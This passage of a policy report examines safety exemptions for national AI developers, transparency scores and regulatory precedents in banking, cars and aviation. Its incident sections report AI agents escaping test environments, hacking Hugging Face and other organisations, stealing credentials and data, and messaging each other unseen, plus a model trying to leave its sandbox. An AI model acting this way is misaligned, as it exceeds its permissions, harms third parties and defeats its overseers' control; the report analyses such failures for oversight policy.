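*Bund prüft größere Beteiligung an KI-Anbieter Cohere* reports that the ministry told *Der Spiegel* it would get "concrete governance guarantees" to protect digital sovereignty. Cohere would commit, among other things, to making Germany more competitive in AI and to securing jobs, research and investment there. None of the guarantees the ministry has described concerns dangerous capabilities or safety tests. Officials might learn from them that Cohere was about to close its Heidelberg laboratory, but not that its next model could write working malware.

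Germany could ask for test results as a condition of a larger investment, but it would then have a conflict of interest, because its stake might lose value if a bad result delayed the model. *Der Spiegel* reports that a secret €4 billion item in the 2027 budget could pay for the investment, and Canada has already put about €1 billion into the company. Officials with that much public money at risk might still insist on a rigorous test, but an authority with no stake could do so more easily.

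A supply contract has a different weakness, which is that the buyer may test only for problems that affect its own use of the model. Suppose a tax office buys a model to answer taxpayers' letters. The office will check whether the answers are correct and whether the model keeps personal data private. It has no reason to spend six weeks testing whether the model can attack a power grid. Such a test also often requires a version without safeguards, which the contract may not let the office use.

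Contracts and shareholdings can replace a reporting obligation only if they provide the authority responsible for safety with the same information. In that case the company has already written the report, so an exemption saves it little.

### Dependence on foreign models

Mensch told the French National Assembly in May that Europe had about two years to build its own AI infrastructure or become a "vassal state", Nolan reports. He said France would do "irreparable" damage by letting foreign models become part of its armed forces. A month later, the US Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. European companies and governments had been seeking access to the Mythos models to find flaws in their own software before attackers did. Mensch told Nolan that this validated Mistral's advice to customers to own their technology, so that nobody can turn it off "from one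 day to another".

He has a good case. A hospital that relies on a model controlled by a foreign government has a security problem that testing will not solve. A domestic model might be worth having even if it were somewhat worse than the best American one.

This doesn't show that the domestic model should go untested. The more a country relies on a single national champion, the more it needs to know about that company's models. Suppose the French army replaced an American model with Mistral's in all its offices. The US government could no longer switch the army's model off, but an undiscovered weakness in it would affect every office at once.

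An exemption would also do very little for independence. Mistral still depends on American companies for chips and some of its cloud computing, and it recently expanded its partnership with Microsoft. Safety tests have no effect on this dependence, but investment does. Marchandon reports that Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl, is putting €500 million into the merged Cohere and €11 billion to €13 billion into a data-centre campus for up to 100,000 AI chips.

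If a government fears that testing will slow its national champion, it can pay for the tests. A $1 million audit is less than a thousandth of what Canada has invested in Cohere. The public would bear the cost of having a national developer, as it does with a direct subsidy, without having to accept an untested model.

A temporary waiver could be reasonable in an emergency. If a foreign supplier cut off a hospital system overnight, officials might let the affected hospitals use a domestic replacement before its review was complete. They could limit the waiver to those hospitals and set a deadline for the developer to finish the tests. This would be much narrower than exempting the company.

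### Do outside tests expose secrets?

Outside testers may learn valuable details about a model, such as how its safeguards work, what data went into it and which attacks succeed against it. The risk of leaks grows with the depth of the audit, since the most thorough kind described in *Frontier AI Auditing* involves continuous access and specialised technical checks. An authority that stored the weaknesses of every frontier model in one place would also be an attractive target for spies.

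Secrecy is a reason to be careful about how a model is tested and who tests it. Evaluators can work on the developer's servers, so the weights stay there. A state can use its own security-cleared staff, as the United States does when it tests models in classified settings. If French officials don't want Americans to examine a French military model, they can have a French institute test it.

The argument is weaker still for open-weight models. Anyone, including foreign intelligence services, can already download Mistral Large 4 and study it for as long as they like. Mistral may want to protect its training data and methods, but evaluators don't need those to find out whether the model can break into a network.

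If confidentiality were enough to justify an exemption, every developer could claim one, because foreign developers have secrets too. OpenAI may worry that the European Commission will leak information to Mistral, just as Mistral may worry about American testers.

### Do safety rules entrench the leaders?

Mensch argued in 2023 that regulation favours large companies. In September 2026 he criticised American developers more sharply, telling CNBC that the US safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told technology companies to stop pretending that their reasons for slowing down were "purely altruistic".

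The charge of self-interest draws on a theory from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. This is one form of regulatory capture. An established company may welcome a costly rule if it costs competitors relatively more. For example, OpenAI could easily accept a compulsory $5 million audit if the same audit took 3.5% of MiniMax's research computing budget. Large companies can also spare more people to advise the authority, so the tests may come to resemble what those companies already do. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google submitted edits to the August framework before most smaller developers had seen it.

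The usual answer is that high thresholds leave small companies out. This deals with most of the problem, but a company that has just crossed the threshold still competes with others that have 30 times its budget. *Automated Compliance* suggests postponing a rule until AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply, which would help smaller developers most. But nobody would have to test the models until they had become very capable.

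Regulatory capture can produce not only rules that favor a company but also exemptions. Corporate Europe Observatory accused Mistral of capturing policy in this way after the company campaigned against the AI Act. A developer that persuades its government to waive a safety test saves money and may pass some of the risk on to the public, so its lobbying deserves as much suspicion as lobbying by a company that wants the test.

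OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit from rules that slowed their smaller rivals, but they can still be right about the risks. Their agents did break into other organisations' systems. The day before Mensch's interview, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that the model did not meet its safety standards. The company may have had other reasons too, but cancelling a flagship product is expensive, so a wish to spread fear about AI is an unlikely explanation.

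Mensch's accusation of negligence is a good argument for outside testing. If his competitors are careless, customers have little reason to trust their assurances and need someone independent to check them. He told CNBC that companies need systems to contain AI agents, which can "do things that you do not expect", and that Mistral gives its business customers tools to monitor theirs. An evaluator could also check whether those tools work.

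Charging developers according to their size would make it harder for leading developers to use testing to disadvantage smaller ones. If each paid 0.1% of its research computing budget, OpenAI would owe $5 million, Z.ai $216,000 and MiniMax $141,000. The total of almost $5.4 million would pay for a $1 million audit of each company and leave more than $2 million for further checks. The authority would still have to stop the largest payer from influencing the tests, perhaps by collecting the money as a levy and choosing the evaluators itself.

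## What authorities can and cannot see when developers are exempt

A developer with no safety duties can withhold four things from an authority: a model's existence, its test results, what has gone wrong with it, and the records needed to check the company's own account. Some of this information still comes out because companies publish it, give evaluators access, or have to report it to another government. The agent incidents of 2026 roughly indicate how much comes out this way, and how late.

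### What each missing duty hides

Under Biden's order, American developers had to tell the Commerce Department about any training run above 10^26 FLOP. Since its repeal, federal officials have mostly relied on companies to tell them about new models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, one of the models behind them was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) called it a "pre-release model" on July 21, then explained a week later that it was a research prototype never intended for release. An official who followed only public announcements would have learned of the model from news of the break-in, and would not have known for another week whether OpenAI was about to release it.

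When developers have no obligation to evaluate their models, an authority sees only the tests they choose to run and publish. Suppose a company tests whether its model can help with biological weapons and publishes the reassuring result. It also tests the model's hacking ability, gets a worrying result and doesn't publish it. An outsider can't tell whether the company withheld the hacking result or never ran the test.

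Incident reports matter partly because each company sees only its own incidents. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, gives the example of a jailbreak that works on one developer's agents and may work on similar agents elsewhere. An authority that received reports from every developer could warn the others before their own reviews found the problem. California's legislators made a similar point in the findings of their 2025 act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), where they wrote that timely reports let the government respond to emerging advanced capabilities that may threaten the public.

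Even a company that reports promptly can be wrong, so an authority also needs the underlying records. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, reported that three models took part in the Hugging Face break-in and that it took only hours. In its later technical report, OpenAI counted two models and dated the intrusion from July 11 to July 13. The later account is probably more accurate because OpenAI had had more time to investigate, but an outsider can't confirm it without the logs.

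### How much developers publish

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to their policy on reporting security incidents. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies, which averaged about 41 points. IBM got 95, while Mistral, xAI and the image company Midjourney averaged 15.

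The average score had been 58 a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Some of the drop comes from changes in method. The researchers replaced many of the questions, and in 2024 they scored only companies that submitted a report about themselves. In 2025 they gathered the information themselves for Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Anthropic and Midjourney, which did not submit one. But some companies did stop disclosing information they had previously shared. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs gave its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10^23 FLOP) and withheld it in 2025, although it was still among the most open companies.

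Training compute is among the things companies disclose least. The European, Californian and New York thresholds all depend on it, so outsiders usually can't tell which developers are exempt.

The other main comparison, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers safety practice. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sorted it under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts gave the companies US letter grades, from F (0) to A+ (4.3), and no company got higher than a C+.

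The reviewers found large gaps even among the leading companies. No company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people do harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI told the institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Of the nine companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published a safety framework, but Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had not.

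Published evaluations are often of limited use to an authority. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually report test results but seldom give enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has seen a test in training can look more capable or safer than it is.

### Developers with and without binding duties

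METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers covered by the European and American state laws. The table shows such duties alongside the two indices. Its second column is approximate because some Chinese models offered in Europe may also exceed 10^25 FLOP.

| Developer | Main frontier safety duties in June 2026 | Safety Index score | Answered the institute's survey? | Transparency Index, 2025 |
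|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | EU and California | 2.66 | Yes | Middle group |
| OpenAI | EU and California | 2.28 | Yes | Middle group |
| Google DeepMind | EU and California | 2.01 | Yes | Middle group |
| Meta | EU, probably California | 1.32 | Yes | Middle group (31) |
| Z.ai | China's rules for public services | 0.88 | Yes | Not scored |
| Alibaba | China's rules for public services | 0.87 | No | Middle group |
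| xAI | EU and California | 0.65 | No | Bottom group (14) |
| DeepSeek | China's rules for public services | 0.47 | No | Middle group |
| Mistral | None known beyond the EU's basic duties | 0.33 | No | Bottom group (18) |

The five developers with European and Californian duties average 1.78 on the Safety Index, and the other four average 0.64. This gap does not establish that binding duties make developers safer, because a company falls under these laws by training very large models, and a company that can afford to do that can also afford a safety team. All five are American and rich. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published safety frameworks before any of the laws applied.

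xAI doesn't fit the pattern at all. It has the same duties as Anthropic and scored a quarter as much. Nor does signing the EU's Code of Practice seem to make much difference to openness, since signatories scored only slightly higher on the Transparency Index. Mistral had signed the whole Code and came near the bottom, while Meta had refused and came in the middle. The researchers finished scoring within about two months of the European duties taking effect, though, so the Code had hardly had time to change anything.

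Anyone can download and test Mistral's or DeepSeek's open models, so an authority can learn things about them that it can't learn about a closed model. But the authority still doesn't see what the developer knew before release.

The Safety Index has its own bias, because a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey, endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence and signed the EU's Code. Signing the Code counts towards the score, so using the scores to show that the Code works would be partly circular. But these indicators belong to only one of six subject areas, and Mistral got an F in the other five. One of those five includes the results of standard safety tests, which don't depend on the company's cooperation, and Mistral and DeepSeek did badly on those too. Alibaba did better than expected for current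 harms, with a C- against Meta's D- and xAI's F, despite having fewer Western duties than either.

Weak evidence suggests that laws lead developers to disclose more. The institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. A better test would follow one company as it crosses a regulatory threshold. If Mistral's Large 4 turns out to have taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train, researchers could compare what Mistral disclosed before and after that model, and check whether the disclosures of a developer that stayed below the threshold changed as much. Mistral has already published some safety results for Large 4, which came out too late for the 2026 index.

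### How the 2026 incidents came to light

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. On July 16 it announced an attack by an unidentified AI agent, KQED reported. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on July 19, told Hugging Face the next day that OpenAI's models were probably responsible, and disclosed the incident publicly on July 21. By then the agents had taken credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

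OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a service inside the company's research environment. OpenAI took that service offline and made some fixes. It resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet the next day.

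Anthropic took much longer to find out about its own incidents. Its models had entered three organisations' systems, the first in April, but neither the company nor the organisations knew until late July, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). One model took several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another released malicious software that stole credentials from a security firm. Anthropic discovered the incidents only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review 141,006 old test runs.

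Even that review, in which Anthropic used AI to search the transcripts, missed a fourth incident, from January. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic found it in August while preparing files for METR.

Outsiders found other incidents. Reuters, drawing on six independent investigators, identified ten more websites where OpenAI's agents had left messages for one another, including a chemistry teacher's page. The messages were closer to spam than to hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute discovered the 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models because it was running the tests itself. The same day the institute published its findings, OpenAI disclosed that two more of its models had escaped tests (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*).

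| Incident | Who found it | Time until the developer knew | Did a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 8 days from the start of the break-in | Not in California, according to the state; disputed in the EU |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations, from April | Anthropic, after OpenAI's announcement | About three months for the earliest | Not in California, according to press reports; disputed in the EU |
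| Fourth Anthropic incident, January | Anthropic, while preparing files for METR | About seven months | Probably not in California; disputed in the EU |
| Models act against real people in British tests | The UK AI Security Institute | Not public | No; the institute ran the tests |
| Mistral Large 4 tries to go beyond its test environment | Mistral | Not public | None known |

### Why the laws missed them

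California's reporting duty took effect in January 2026, before all the incidents in the table. It mostly covers deaths and injuries. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a developer must report loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with a model's weights, if the incident kills or injures someone. It must also report harm large enough to meet the law's definition of a catastrophe, but a stolen database meets none of these conditions.

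Mission Local reported that the state therefore concluded the Hugging Face hack didn't reach the threshold. LawAI, a legal research organisation, considers it "far from clear" whether the hack reached the threshold under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The doubt probably comes from the clause on models that deceive their engineers to evade monitoring. OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, not deception, so its lawyers couldn't simply rely on the exception for tests. But someone would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and made a catastrophe materially more likely.

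The EU's rules are broader as written, though lawyers disagree about whether they cover internal tests. That uncertainty may already have kept some reports from reaching the AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The company has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

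Federal law imposed no fallback duty to report incidents. Mehta notes that neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department's export-control bureau has a mandate to collect AI incident reports, and the White House task force did not demand any until October.

A wider reporting duty would not have solved the whole problem, because the deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident. Anthropic could have obeyed a 24-hour rule and still reported its January incident in August. OpenAI went public two days after detecting the suspicious activity, sooner than New York's 72-hour deadline.

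The duty might have helped more with the warning signs. If developers had to report serious containment failures inside their own systems, New York's deadline would have required OpenAI to report its July 5 discovery by July 8, three days before the break-in began. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 20, a week after the break-in ended. Officials might not have done anything useful in three days, but someone at OpenAI would have had to decide whether the event was serious. According to the company's technical report, its incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication at the time.

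According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI now wants the state to make developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would address both the discovery problem and the narrow definition. It would cover the Hugging Face hack and the database that Anthropic's model copied, but probably not the messages on the chemistry page.

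Courts can order a company to hand over documents, so they may obtain more information, but slowly. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in November and called the Hugging Face attack only one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He filed the case four months after the hack, under public nuisance and unfair competition law. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has.

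### Mistral's contained attempt

Mistral's Large 4 also tried to go beyond its test environment, but the company stopped it. Pierre Stock said Mistral had expected this, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*. He did not say how often it happened, how far the model got or whether anyone outside the company had checked.

Mistral may well be right, and nothing public contradicts it. It also deserves some credit for mentioning an attempt that harmed nobody. But a developer's belief that its test environment is sealed is weak evidence that it is. Anthropic mistakenly believed for months that its models were cut off from the internet. OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test environment that the same post described as "highly isolated".

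An authority would learn a lot from contained attempts. If Mistral had stopped a single attempt at the first barrier, its safeguards would look good. If it had stopped 40 attempts, six of them at the last barrier, an official would want to see better barriers before the next model. Stock's statement fits both cases. A duty to report near misses would let an authority tell the two cases apart, but no known rule requires Mistral to report them, and a narrow incident law would not require any developer to do so.

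### Does voluntary access give as much information?

Voluntary access has produced some of the best evidence about frontier models. Britain's institute saw misbehaviour that no law required anyone to disclose, and Anthropic might never have found its fourth incident without METR's request for transcripts. OpenAI also brought in METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, to study its models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident and publish their own findings.

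Two developers have gone further and placed evaluators inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

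People who work inside Anthropic for months probably learn more about its models than California's Office of Emergency Services does from a quarterly summary. They can see unfinished work, talk to engineers, and contradict the company. METR has said that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

The redactions limit the assessment more seriously than the word "narrow" suggests. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up too. That is a fair reason to withhold it from competitors, but not from a government. A company with a reporting obligation could give the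 authority the full version and publish a shorter one, whereas under a voluntary agreement the authority may get no more than the public does.

Companies can also decline to answer, and those with the weakest records have done so most often. Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, and xAI stopped answering after taking part in every earlier edition. An official can't tell whether a company that doesn't answer is hiding bad results, has no results or has too few staff to respond. The institute admits it struggles to distinguish poor disclosure from poor safety practice.

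Voluntary commitments also change when they become inconvenient. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A company could likewise restrict evaluators' access, and would be most tempted to do so just after they had found something damaging. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also pay some of their outside testers, which adds to the pressure on those testers.

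A legal duty does not guarantee disclosure either. California lets developers leave trade secrets out of their published frameworks, and a South Korean developer that refuses to cooperate risks a fine of about $20,000. A duty gives an authority more than a voluntary agreement only if officials can demand the records, understand them and impose a penalty large enough to matter to the company. The European Commission can demand records and impose such penalties, but the groups behind the open letter that Uuk summarised want the EU to build up its ability to understand the records.

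Voluntary reviews by METR work best alongside a legal duty to report to officials. METR's staff can find problems that officials wouldn't know to ask about, and the duty covers companies that would never invite METR in.

### When another government has the information

A developer exempt at home may still have duties abroad. No US federal law requires OpenAI to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, but EU law does because OpenAI offers the model in the EU. The EU's AI Office could therefore receive test results that the US government does not, and it would have no obvious reason to share a company's confidential documents with a government that objects to European technology rules.

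Foreign duties help least with models that a company uses only internally. Mehta writes that internal tools never intended for sale remain largely outside any formal regime. OpenAI's prototype, which drove most of the Hugging Face attack, was such a model. California is a partial exception because it requires regular summaries of risks from internal use.

Incidents also cross borders more easily than reports about them do. Uuk writes that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has warned that cases like the Hugging Face hack are often international and likely to recur, and that she is raising the matter at the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Mehta proposes that authorities agree on a common reporting form and recognise one another's procedures, as bank supervisors do. Authorities in London or Washington could then also learn from a report to Brussels about a flaw that several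 developers' models share.

This works only if some government imposes a duty that covers the model. If Mistral Large 4 is below the EU and American thresholds and the Commission doesn't designate it, no authority in Europe or the United States is entitled to a safety evaluation of it, and authorities could share only what Mistral chose to tell them.

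## Delays and favours for national firms in banking, cars and aviation

Governments have also delayed or softened safety rules for national firms in older industries, and official inquiries have documented some of the results. Britain and the EU postponed bank capital rules because the United States had not adopted them. Supporters of AI exemptions argue similarly when they point to rivals that face lighter rules. Regulators also trusted national companies such as Wirecard, Volkswagen and Boeing too much and missed serious problems.

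### Bank capital rules that waited for America

A bank's capital is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. If a bank has €8 million of capital, it can lose €8 million on bad loans and still repay everyone it owes. More capital makes the bank safer, but its owners would often rather use the money to trade more or pay it out as dividends.

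The Basel Committee, made up of central banks and supervisors from 27 jurisdictions, agrees on minimum capital standards for banks. Its *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) notes that the Committee's decisions have no legal force, so each member has to write them into its own law. The Committee published the last parts of Basel III, its response to the 2008 financial crisis, in 2017 and 2019, and members agreed to apply them from January 1, 2023.

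Britain missed that date and later planned to start in January 2026. In January 2025 its bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, postponed the rules by another year to wait for clearer American plans, and also cited competitiveness and growth. But it kept January 1, 2030 as the date for full application, so banks have three years to phase in the rules instead of four. Its *PS1/26* (2026) confirmed the start on January 1, 2027, with an extra year for the models that banks use to calculate their own market risk.

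The EU has applied most of the final rules since January 2025, but not those on market risk, the danger that the shares, bonds and derivatives a bank holds will lose value. EU law let the Commission postpone these rules by up to two years to protect fair competition, and the Commission used the full two years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) explains that in June 2024 the United States had neither adopted the rules nor made clear when it would.

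The Commission could not postpone the rules again, so on June 4, 2026, it adopted three years of relief, ending on December 31, 2029. A bank whose capital requirement would rise under the new rules may multiply it by a factor that cancels the increase. For example, if the requirement went from €1 billion to €1.25 billion, a factor of 0.8 would bring it back to €1 billion. The rules would then apply to the bank without requiring it to hold more capital.

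The relief also keeps a test of banks' risk models but suspends its main consequence. Normally, a trading desk that fails the test has to calculate its capital requirement with a standard formula. During the three years, supervisors will still see the results, but a desk that fails can keep using its model.

The European Parliament and the national governments had three months to object to the relief, which they could extend to six, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*. LexBlog (2026) reported that they were still examining it in August. If they don't block it, it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

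Meanwhile, the American rules have become weaker. Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026) reports that a strict proposal from 2023 failed because Congress, the banks and some Federal Reserve governors opposed it. The replacement, proposed in March 2026, would cut the capital that the largest banks must hold by up to an estimated 4.8%, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*. The Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress on December 1 that she expected a final vote that month, according to Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026).

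Britain and the EU thus waited for a rule that will probably be less strict for America's biggest banks than the current one. This gives European banks a new reason to ask for relief. In May the Commission was already planning to make some of its changes permanent to keep pace with the United States, according to *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026).

Canada adopted the market risk rules early, but in 2025 it paused the remaining increases in another requirement, which limits how much a bank can reduce its required capital by using its own models. Investment Executive reports that the pause is indefinite and that banks will get at least two years' notice before it ends.

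The amounts involved are small on average. The Basel Committee (2026) estimated from June 2025 data that full adoption would raise the minimum core capital required of large international banks by 1.7%, and by 1.0% in Europe. The banks in its sample were €1.0 billion short of the final requirements in total, while the large ones held more than €3,000 billion of the highest-quality capital. Some banks with big trading businesses would face much larger increases. But for most European banks, the rules were not the competitive threat used to justify the delay, and delaying them gave up little protection.

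### A delay that improved the rule

One delay to the same market risk rules was useful. The Basel Committee adopted a first version in January 2016. Its overseers found technical problems with how the rules calculated capital, and in December 2017 they asked for a review. The corrected version came out in January 2019.

The EU didn't make either version binding at first. Under a 2019 law, banks had to report how much capital the new rules would require before they had to hold it. This let supervisors watch how banks were preparing and lawmakers take account of further changes. If the EU had enforced the 2016 version at once, banks would have built expensive systems for calculations that the Committee was about to correct.

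During this delay, a committee was responsible for fixing a known fault. The later postponements depended mainly on what the United States would do, which no European official could control. They may also have had some technical benefit, since the Commission says trading desks failed the model test even when their models were not necessarily at fault. But the Commission was also looking for ways to help its banks, so its account is weaker evidence than the 2019 correction.

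Europe's wait for technical standards under the Digital Omnibus is more like the earlier delay. South Korea's grace period could also help improve its law, but officials will learn little from it unless developers report to them during it.

The competitiveness delays have not caused any known bank failure in Britain or the EU either. This is only mildly reassuring, because extra capital matters most in a crisis.

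### Wirecard

Wirecard, a payments company near Munich, joined Germany's main share index in 2018, the year its market value peaked at about €24 billion. In January 2019 the Financial Times began reporting suspected accounting fraud at Wirecard's Singapore office, and the share price fell sharply.

On February 18, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, prohibited investors from opening or increasing short positions in Wirecard for two months. Short sellers borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back at a lower price, so they profit from exposing a fraud. BaFin had never imposed such a ban for a single company. It cited Wirecard's importance to the economy and a threat to confidence in the German market. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists and several traders, whom it suspected of manipulating the market.

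The journalists were right. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Philippine bank accounts probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency on June 25. Its shares closed that day below €4, down from more than €100 just over a week earlier. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published a review of the German supervision in November 2020. It criticised BaFin's lack of independence from the finance ministry and its weak controls on share trading by its own staff. ESMA had shown little better judgement itself in 2019, when it endorsed the short-selling ban.

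The way Germany classified Wirecard made the problem worse. BaFin treated the parent as a technology company and directly supervised only its banking subsidiary. A small private panel had first responsibility for checking the group's accounts. In February 2019 BaFin asked the panel to examine Wirecard, and the panel had not finished when the company collapsed 16 months later. An AI developer just below a compute threshold can similarly avoid close supervision because of how the law classifies it.

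BaFin could have investigated the traders and Wirecard's accounts equally hard without banning short selling, which signalled to investors that it believed the company. Its defenders can argue that it had to take possible market manipulation seriously. Short sellers do sometimes spread false rumours, and Munich prosecutors had passed on an allegation of a planned attack on the share price, though that allegation came from Wirecard itself.

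### Diesel cars

A carmaker could choose which EU country approved a new model, and the approval was valid throughout the EU. The carmaker also paid the laboratory that did the tests. National authorities therefore had reasons to be lenient with their own manufacturers, and with foreign ones that might otherwise seek approval in another country.

The emissions test followed a fixed pattern of speeds in a laboratory. Volkswagen's software detected this pattern and ran the exhaust controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. EU law already prohibited such software, with some exceptions to protect the engine, so the weakness was in enforcement.

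The European Parliament's inquiry committee reported in 2017 that the Commission's own researchers had measured large gaps between laboratory and road emissions years before the scandal. National authorities still did not look for cheating software until after September 2015. Governments also took years to agree on a road test, partly because some wanted to limit the burden on their car industries.

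Outsiders exposed the cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on American roads with portable equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and the other 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly complied. American regulators followed up on the results and publicly accused Volkswagen on September 18, 2015.

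Volkswagen then admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The United States, which had caught the company, had fewer than 600,000 of them, or about one in twenty, while Europe had some 8.5 million. Chossière and colleagues (2017) estimated that the excess emissions from Volkswagen cars sold in Germany between 2008 and 2015 would cause about 1,200 early deaths in Europe, most of them outside Germany.

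European governments remained lenient even after the scandal. In October 2015 they agreed that new diesel models could emit up to 2.1 times the legal limit in the road tests due to start in 2017, falling to 1.5 times from 2020. They wanted to give manufacturers time to redesign their cars. The concession was at least scheduled to shrink, and officials could now see how much cars emitted on the road.

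Italy, like Germany, defended its own industry. German officials suspected that some Fiat models reduced their exhaust cleaning after 22 minutes, slightly longer than the laboratory test, which takes about 20. Italy, which had approved the cars, rejected the accusation. Germany could not withdraw an Italian approval. In 2017 the European Commission opened a case against Italy for failing to act.

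### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that American airliners are safe, but it lets employees paid by the manufacturer do part of the work. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, according to the House Transportation Committee's final report (2020).

There are good reasons for delegation. Boeing's engineers know their aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, and the FAA would need many more staff to do all the certification work itself. The FAA had delegated some certification for decades while flying became much safer. Manufacturers also argued that slow certification put them at a disadvantage to foreign competitors, and in October 2018 Congress told the FAA to use delegation as fully as possible.

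Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo. It wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. The MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, using data from only one sensor at a time.

During development, Boeing increased how far the MCAS software moved the tail surface in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and extended the software to low-speed flight. The FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not know about the low-speed extension when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

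Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA told pilots how to respond to a faulty sensor but let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

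China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the EU did so a day later. The FAA followed on March 13 and kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months. In December 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over delegated work and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

### How the cases compare with AI

| Case | End date? | Did the authority get the information? | Could outsiders test? | Who bore the harm? | Did foreign authorities act? |
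|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel III delays | Yes, but the EU followed its delay with more relief | Mostly, through bank reports | Only from published accounts | No known harm so far | American inaction caused the delay |
| Wirecard | Two months for the ban | It had warnings but not reliable accounts | Partly, from documents and visits | Investors, lenders and staff | Singapore's police raided offices in February 2019 |
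| Diesel | None for weak enforcement | It had signs of high road emissions | Yes, with a car and equipment | People breathing the air, many of them abroad | Yes, the United States |
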